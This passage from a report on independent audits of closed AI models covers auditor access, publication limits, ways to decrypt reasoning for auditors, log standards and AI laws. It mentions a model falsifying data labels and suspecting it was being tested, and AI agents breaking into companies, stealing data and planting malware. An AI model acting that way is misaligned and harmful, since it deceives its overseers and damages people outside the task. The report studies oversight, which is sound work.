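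Short deadlines also affect ordinary testing before release. Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of OpenAI's Astra model, two of them with visible reasoning. The model falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but in 41–51% of samples it mentioned that it might be in a test. Because of this and the three-day limit, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's behaviour either way. It needed more time to find out whether the good behaviour would continue when the model did not suspect a test.

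### Control over publication

Auditors may not be free to disclose what they learn. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks. They said the companies feared that findings could reveal trade secrets, or that evaluators working in their offices could carry information to rivals. The parties had discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone from working inside two developers at once.

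Both companies had taken a different position in public. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". The terms they later agreed to are a compromise. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's conclusions but can require METR to remove some sensitive information.

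The first major result shows how much that exception can cover. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

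Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a detailed account of how it speeds up research would help anyone trying to do the same. It had warned in October that it could not publish everything, because some information would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. But METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on points where another expert might have disagreed. The underlying problem is that the facts developers most want to protect are often the ones that matter for judging a model's risk, as someone who told Reuters about past dealings with the companies pointed out.

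OpenAI's agreements contain several restrictions of this kind:

- Apollo may not publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so.
- OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.
- Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

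The restriction on internal models is the most serious of these. The model that caused most of the damage in July was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. If Transluce found similar behaviour in another such model, the board's committee would learn of it but the public would not.

In the Hugging Face investigation, the limits did less harm. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed them to publish 30, and they paraphrased others. METR said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where noted in the report. In an earlier exercise with four developers, METR first wrote a private report for each company, and each company then approved the non-public information that could appear in the public version.

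### Researchers without an agreement

Most researchers will never work inside a developer's office. Some asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption from section 1201 of the DMCA, which bans bypassing technical locks, to test generative AI systems for bias and other harmful behaviour. The Office declined to recommend the exemption in October 2024.

The Copyright Office accepted that the research was important, but it attributed the obstacles to the companies' control over their online platforms rather than to section 1201's ban on breaking digital locks. A researcher who probes a chatbot for weaknesses may lose their account for breaking the terms of service, and an exemption from the ban would not restore it. The Office thought Congress or other agencies might be better placed to act.

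The Office's ruling is the closest thing to an official answer on whether locks or a lack of permission keep outsiders from studying AI, and it points to a lack of permission. The ruling is limited, because the Office had to decide only whether section 1201 itself was causing the harm, and it ruled before encrypted reasoning blocks became common. Customers already hold those blocks, so a request about them would raise a different question.

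### Which obstacles matter most

The obstacles differ in whether an auditor can overcome them without the developer's help:

| Obstacle | Can the auditor overcome it alone? | Evidence that it limited audits |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Usually, with enough work | Weak: it cost the Hugging Face team effort but did not stop them |
| Encryption | No | Strong for outsiders, weak for auditors with an agreement |
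| Permission | No | Strong |
| Scope | No | Strong, though the details of Apollo's case are in dispute |
| Time | Partly, with more people or AI agents | Moderate: METR and Apollo both describe its effects |
| Publication | No | Strong for what the public learns, not for what auditors learn |

Permission matters most, because a developer that grants it also sets the scope, the time and the rules for publication. Once auditors have access, scope seems to limit them more than anything else. METR's time grew from two days to six because OpenAI kept inviting the team back, but extra days would not have let the team examine questions that the agreement excluded. For the public, publication rules are at least as important, as the redactions at Anthropic show.

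Premise 4 is therefore wrong about how secrecy stops auditors, but partly right about why. Developers show approved auditors material that they keep from rivals, and none of the auditors in these cases failed because they could not decode a file. But fear of rivals is the main reason developers give for restricting what auditors may publish, and one reason they screen auditors so closely. Information withheld to keep it from competitors can therefore be kept from the public too, even when an auditor has seen it.

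The evidence is weakest on the auditors whom developers turned away, since they have no findings to publish and may not want to complain. Even auditors who get access have reasons to be tactful. METR stood by the conclusions of its report on the Hugging Face breach, but admitted that while drafting it, worry about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions. The evidence that file formats don't obstruct audits is also limited, because the 2026 agreements have auditors work on the developer's computers, where the developer's own software reads the files. Format could matter much more if a court or regulator ever seized a closed model's weights without the company's cooperation.

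## Where the comparison fails, and how auditors could read what rivals may not

A company that wants its program to open a competitor's files lacks information that the competitor keeps secret, and so does an auditor who wants to check a closed AI model. But the auditor's concern is safety, which changes who needs the information and how much harm its release could do. Some of these differences make it easier to give access to auditors than to rivals, while others make the auditor's job harder.

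### What rivals and auditors want

World Programming Limited studied SAS's software to sell a substitute for it. An auditor has no model to sell, so a developer doesn't lose customers just by letting an auditor read its logs.

Developers can reply that an auditor may still carry secrets to a competitor. If an auditor learned of a method that makes training 10% cheaper, it could save a rival $20 million on a $200 million training run. The auditor might pass the method on deliberately, let it slip or take a job with the rival. This worry is plausible because METR has people at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

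The usual rules on auditors' independence do not cover leaks. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that under the AI audit law Illinois passed in 2026, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. These rules make it harder for a developer to buy a favorable report, but an auditor could follow them all and still leak the developer's secrets. Developers therefore have a fair claim to confidentiality, but not to exemption from audits.

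A second difference is that an audit can work with far fewer readers than a specification, which has to reach anyone who might write a compatible program. If one team reads the logs of the railway's 300 cancelled bookings and finds that the model misread an instruction, the railway can correct the instruction without anyone else seeing the logs.

However, that one team may make mistakes or be a poor choice for the audit. Regulators approved Volkswagen's diesel cars for years before university engineers, working without a regulator's appointment, found the problem. "A few" should therefore mean more than one team, and someone besides the developer should help choose them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on oversight of the most capable models, would let a government official order a further assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings.

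### What publication would expose

Microsoft exposed nobody's spreadsheets when it published the Excel format. Someone who knows that the last two bytes of Ann's entry in a file hold her age still needs the file to learn that she is 40. Publishing a log would reveal the data itself, as publishing the file would.

Publishing weights is riskier than publishing a format specification, because anyone could then run the model and train away its safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* summarises the argument of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that once the weights are out, the developer can no longer revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse. Microsoft could correct a mistake in its specification by posting a new version, and the old one would do little harm beyond wasting programmers' time.

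The companies that make this argument also profit from it. Critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, say greater scrutiny of open models could entrench the largest companies in the name of safety. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former adviser to the Biden White House, told Axios that researchers can modify and study open-weight models more freely than closed ones. OpenAI has published the weights of gpt-oss, so it does not think publication is always too dangerous.

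But this dispute is about publication, which an audit doesn't require. A vetted auditor can examine a model on the developer's own computers, so the developer can't refuse an audit on the grounds that published weights cannot be recalled. The developer could object that a thief might bribe or hack each additional person with access. That risk is a reason to vet auditors and prevent copying, and it applies to employees too.

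A developer may still cite security to avoid scrutiny. One way to tell is to ask for information of little use to an attacker or competitor, such as how long the company keeps its logs or how many requests from auditors it has refused. If the developer withholds that too, security is probably not the only reason.

### People who never chose the product

A firm with ten years of letters in Word format had at least chosen Word, but closed software can also harm people who never chose it, as when a Tesla on Autopilot killed Naibel Benavides Leon. Three companies were in a similar position in 2026, when Anthropic's models broke into their systems after a contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026, *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*). The models stole data from one company and planted malware in another.

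Nobody detected these break-ins when they happened. Anthropic found them months later, when it reviewed its records after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic had reported four such cases by the end of September. Freedman and Hadfield argue that the public would never have known if the companies had kept quiet. Both support independent verification, and Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that works on it, but Anthropic's disclosure supports their point about detection.

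A customer can negotiate for readable logs or switch suppliers. The companies that Anthropic's models attacked had no say in how Anthropic tested its models, and no reason to ask for the test logs. They were in a worse position than the Dutch laboratory, which at least knew that a crash had happened and which car had recorded it.

Software formats also affected people who had not chosen the software. Needing to open Word documents received by email was one reason to buy Word. But an unreadable attachment usually led to lost time or the purchase of a program, not to a death. Injured strangers can also sue and demand records, as Benavides Leon's family did, but they first have to know who harmed them, and her family waited years for the data.

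People outside the contract can't bargain for a duty to keep and disclose records, so the law needs to impose one. Protecting these people is also a reason to limit who reads the logs, because the railway's passengers appear in them and have not agreed to let strangers study their records.

### What remains after the data is readable

A reader who knows the rules for Ann's entry can understand it completely. A readable file of weights might show that the number in row 12, column 900 of an array is 0.0137, but no manual explains what that number does. Even tests of a model's behaviour can be hard to interpret. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to design evaluations that reliably measure what the assessors want to know.

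Joel Spolsky might have objected that a specification didn't solve a rival's problem either, since a perfect clone of Word would still have taken thousands of years of work, so the difference is partly one of degree. But a programmer cloning Word could print the same document from both programs and compare the pages, while an auditor looking for a hidden objective or a backdoor often has no correct answer to compare with.

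Weights can still be useful to auditors. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) gives the example of auditing a language model's guardrails, the safeguards it acquired in training. An auditor with access to the weights can train the model a little further and see whether the guardrails still hold. The auditor doesn't need to understand any individual weight, and could run the test on the developer's computers without taking a copy. Diakopoulos argues that access should match the scope of the audit, balanced against intellectual property, security and privacy.

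### Decryption for auditors

If only a few people need access, a developer can provide it in several ways without publishing anything. The simplest is to hand over the reasoning as readable text, as OpenAI did for METR. This takes little work because the developer can already decrypt the blocks, but the auditor has to trust that the text is the original.

A technique called a commitment would remove most of that need for trust. Suppose the railway's model cancels a booking and the developer returns the usual encrypted reasoning block:

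1. The developer's software joins the reasoning to a long random number and computes a hash of the result. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single letter.
2. The developer sends the hash to the railway with the encrypted block, and the railway stores both.
3. If a dispute arises, the developer gives an auditor the reasoning and the random number.
4. The auditor computes the hash again and compares it with the one in the railway's log.

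If the two match, the developer has not changed the text since the night of the cancellation. The random number prevents anyone from guessing a short piece of reasoning and checking the guess against the hash. The method would add less than 100 bytes to each block. A developer could still commit to false text at the start, but it would not yet know which of its millions of records anyone would ask about.

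The developer could also derive a separate key for each block from a master key and give the auditor only the 300 keys it needs. A single key for all customers would let the auditor decrypt far too much. At 32 bytes each, the 300 keys would take up less than 10 kilobytes.

None of these methods shows whether the reasoning accurately describes why the model acted. They also can be used only if the developer is willing to release the text or the keys, or if a law or contract requires it to.

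### Work on the developer's premises

American software patent cases provide a model. A company that accuses a competitor of infringing its patent often needs evidence from the competitor's source code. Courts let outside experts read the code but keep it from the accusing company's own engineers.

The model order of the federal court for Northern California, which hears many technology disputes, lets experts inspect code in a secured room on a computer with no network connection. They may not copy the code electronically, but they can request paper copies of limited portions. People who see the most sensitive technical material may not help draft patents in the same field until two years after the case ends.

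An AI version of that last rule could temporarily bar auditors from working for a competing developer. This would partly address the fear that auditors will carry secrets to rivals, but it might also deter some of the few people with the necessary skills.

Inspection in a locked room works better for source code than for logs. The team that investigated the Hugging Face breach worked at OpenAI's offices and needed AI agents to get through about 1,300 transcripts. Auditing such logs takes powerful computers and search tools, which in practice the developer provides. The developer may then be able to see what the auditors search for, which would show a developer with something to hide where they were looking.

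This method also makes findings hard to check, because if nothing leaves the building, a second expert has to go there too to test the first one's conclusions. A ban on taking notes would make checking much harder, since nobody can remember 1,300 transcripts.

### Sealed hardware that returns only results

The approved machines that can protect weights from thieves could also run an auditor's tests. The auditor would not see the weights, and the developer would not see the test questions, so it could not train the model to pass them. A test might work as follows:

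1. The auditor and the developer agree on a program and on what it may output.
2. A protected machine loads the program and proves to both sides that it is running that program unaltered.
3. The developer's key server then releases the key to the weights, and the auditor's server releases the key to the questions.
4. The machine runs the test and returns only the agreed result, for example that the model gave dangerous help on 12 of 500 questions.

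Such a result reveals very little about the weights. A count between 0 and 500 carries at most about nine bits of information, and two terabytes of weights contain 16 trillion bits. Copying the weights in this way would take nearly two trillion tests. But smaller secrets are easier to extract. An auditor who may choose the questions freely needs only seven yes-or-no answers to find the number of layers in a model that has between 1 and 128.

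Results can also reveal private information about individuals. Suppose an auditor asks for the average age of ten passengers, which is 31, and then for the average of the same passengers without Ann, which is 30. The ages add up to 310 in the first case and 270 in the second, so Ann is 40. The machine can block questions that overlap too much or add small random errors to its answers, but either makes the audit less precise.

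A proof of which program ran does not show that it used the product's weights. The developer could load a better-behaved model for the test. To prevent this, the developer could publish a hash of the weight file when it releases the model. The sealed machine would compute the hash of the file it loaded and report it with the result. Machines that serve customers would have to do the same, or the developer could still serve them a different model.

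The main drawback of a sealed machine is that the auditor has to know in advance what to test. It works well for repeating a fixed test on every new version of a model, but poorly for investigating an incident, because investigators often find what matters by reading material that surprises them. It also can't show how the company uses the model or whether its staff ignored a warning.

### Common log formats

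Once auditors have access, a common format would save them work. Three efforts are relevant, and they do different jobs.

Inspect is free software from the UK's AI Security Institute for testing models. Its logs record each test's settings and, for each question, the messages, tool calls, scores and errors. An auditor can open a colleague's log and see how the model arrived at a score. If a developer has supplied only encrypted reasoning, Inspect can mark the reasoning as redacted, so a reader at least knows something is missing.

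OpenTelemetry is a set of open standards for recording what software does in everyday use. Its conventions for generative AI label each item the same way, whichever company made the model. For example, `gen_ai.request.model` holds the name of the requested model, and `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` holds the length of its output. If a railway and a bank both used these labels, an auditor could search their logs with one program.

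OpenTelemetry also records when each step started and ended. With such records, the investigators of the Hugging Face breach might not have had to estimate when the agents acted. The records would not have helped with the message board the agents improvised, because no standard covers an unplanned format.

By default, the conventions leave out the text of prompts and answers, which can be bulky and private. A log can therefore follow the conventions exactly and still omit what the auditor most needs. Recording everything would take about 3.6 terabytes over six months, assuming a million requests a day at an illustrative 20 kilobytes each.

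**ISO/IEC 24970**, an international standards project on logging in AI systems, is more general than the other two. It sets out what a logging system should be able to do and what information an event record should contain, so that companies can choose which events to log based on their product's risks.

A logging standard would carry more weight in Europe if the EU adopted it as a harmonised standard, because the law presumes that companies following a harmonised standard comply with the rules it covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Only one harmonised standard for the AI Act had appeared by October 2026, and it covers quality management rather than logs.

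All three formats would make logs easier to read, as the published formats for voting machines do. But none of them can decrypt a reasoning block, which would still be encrypted inside a clearly labelled field.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the only one of the main AI laws with a general duty to keep logs. The duty covers "high-risk" systems, such as those companies use to select job applicants. *Article 12* requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The duty was due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed it to 2 December 2027 for most uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products, such as machinery, that already have their own safety rules.

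According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must make it possible to identify when the system may present a risk, monitor it after it goes on the market and monitor how it operates. Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, normally requires the system's provider to keep the logs for at least six months, "to the extent such logs are under their control".

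Suppose the railway adapts an AI assistant it bought to rank job applicants. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) explains that a deployer that repurposes another company's system for a high-risk use takes on the provider's obligations. The railway would then have to meet the logging rules, but the model's developer would hold the key to the reasoning.

A completely unreadable log would fail, because nobody could use it to identify risks or monitor the system. Article 13 also requires the provider's instructions to explain, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs.

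A log with readable events and encrypted reasoning would probably satisfy Article 12, which does not mention a model's reasoning. The applicant's details, the time and the resulting rank are all events. An applicant's lawyer could argue that the railway cannot identify a risk of discrimination from a log without the reasoning. The railway could answer that it can find discrimination by comparing the ranks of different groups, as in the bias estimates of Goyal and colleagues.

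It is also unclear whether the encrypted block is "under their control", because the railway can store or delete it but can't read it. If control means possession, the railway has to keep the block for six months, but if control requires the ability to read the data, the railway may not have to keep it at all. A court would have to decide. The best solution for the railway would be a contract that obliges the developer to decrypt blocks on request.

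The European Commission has much stronger powers over developers of general-purpose models, which it has been able to use since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and other information it needs to check whether a developer complies. Under Article 92, its AI Office can evaluate a model if the documents are not enough or if it needs to investigate serious risks across the EU. The Commission can request access through the developer's interface or other technical means, including source code. If a developer refuses access or supplies incomplete or misleading information, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

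If the Commission asked for reasoning that the developer can decrypt, sending the encrypted log without the key would hardly count as supplying the information. But the Commission has to specify what it wants, so it could face the same difficulty as the Dutch authorities did with Tesla.

Article 92 also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations on its behalf. This is closer to what the court in *Microsoft v Commission* was prepared to accept than to the open-ended trustee it rejected. The experts could read material that rivals may not see, because the Act requires those who apply it to protect trade secrets. However, these powers belong to the Commission, so an academic or an injured person cannot use them.

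### California, Illinois and other states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report certain serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups New York's amended RAISE Act with SB 53 and describes independent verification as the new element in Illinois.

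SB 53 does not require developers to keep logs of what their models do or to show such logs to an auditor, so an unreadable log would not breach it. An incident report needs little more than the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short description. The law's protection for employees may be more useful to outsiders than any rule about records, because an employee can reveal that a record exists.

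Illinois was the first state to require independent audits. Its governor signed the law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company becomes a large developer, whichever is later (McDermott, *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*). The auditor must receive all materials reasonably necessary for the audit.

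A developer that gave its Illinois auditor encrypted reasoning without the key would have a weak case if the auditor needed to read it, but the auditor may not need to. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), in a version from May, limits the audit to whether the developer has complied with the law's requirements, chiefly by following its own published framework. If the framework does not mention monitoring a model's reasoning, the developer could argue that the auditor does not need the reasoning logs.

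Two other states are preparing for audits without requiring them yet. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the Transparency Coalition, which lobbies for such laws, reports that California will set up working groups on standards for auditors and a public register. Only registered auditors will be allowed to offer or conduct AI audits. Virginia has told a commission to recommend a licensing system. Registration could keep out incompetent auditors, but depending on how California defines an audit, it might also burden academics who test models on their own initiative.

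### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would introduce two kinds of outside review nationwide. Most large developers would need an annual audit of whether they follow their own framework. The very largest would also need a licensed "independent verification organisation" to judge whether the framework is good enough. The table compares both with the Illinois audit, as set out in the May 2026 amendment.

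| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER annual audit | FRONTIER ongoing assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over $500 million in revenue in a year | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development in three years |
| Frequency | Yearly | Yearly | A report at least every six months |
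| Access | Necessary materials | Necessary materials, records, staff and systems | Necessary unredacted materials, records, staff and systems, on request |
| Limits the developer may set | Bans on notes and copies, review on its premises, confidentiality | The same | Reasonable measures "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information |
| Public report | Developer may redact, with reasons | Developer may redact, with reasons | The same, but a government official can review the redactions |

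The ongoing assessment gives an auditor the best terms. Withholding a decryption key has much the same effect as redacting the text, so a developer that supplied only encrypted logs would probably breach the duty to provide unredacted records. It could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The assessor would also have to report any important limit on its access, including such a refusal.

The bill would not ensure that the logs exist. It requires developers and assessors to keep assessment reports and supporting materials for five years, but includes no general requirement to record what a model does. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight begins too late unless records are made at the time. The car's copy of the Tesla collision snapshot, for example, survived only by luck.

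The bill would require developers to provide the summaries in their public reports on new models in machine-readable form, and the Illinois amendment has a similar rule. The bill would also let the government set formats for required reports and submissions. None of these rules would cover weights or logs, so the clearest format rule would apply to the summaries, which are already the easiest material to read.

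The FRONTIER Act's duty to report incidents is broader than the one in Illinois. The Illinois amendment counts the loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act has no such condition, so a developer might have to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face within 72 hours.

In September 2026 the bill was still before a House committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Trahan, one of the sponsors, says the bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, and names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. In its present form, the bill could therefore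 replace the Illinois audits before the first one takes place.

### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX also made voluntary promises when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Under its four layers of control, each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess them, and have an independent board committee oversee the process. Mascellino notes that the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although President Trump called it morally binding.

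The companies set their first deadlines at a meeting with the government on 3 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that they will form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They are also to announce by then how they will introduce the controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same date.

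*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that no date has been set for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who has not yet seen any logs.

The reported commitments also don't mention logs, decryption or what an auditor may read. A company could keep its promise to hire an auditor even if the auditor received only encrypted reasoning and reported that it couldn't tell whether the controls worked. The contracts that the companies sign will determine whether auditors get readable records under the Accord, and none of the reported commitments requires the companies to publish those contracts.
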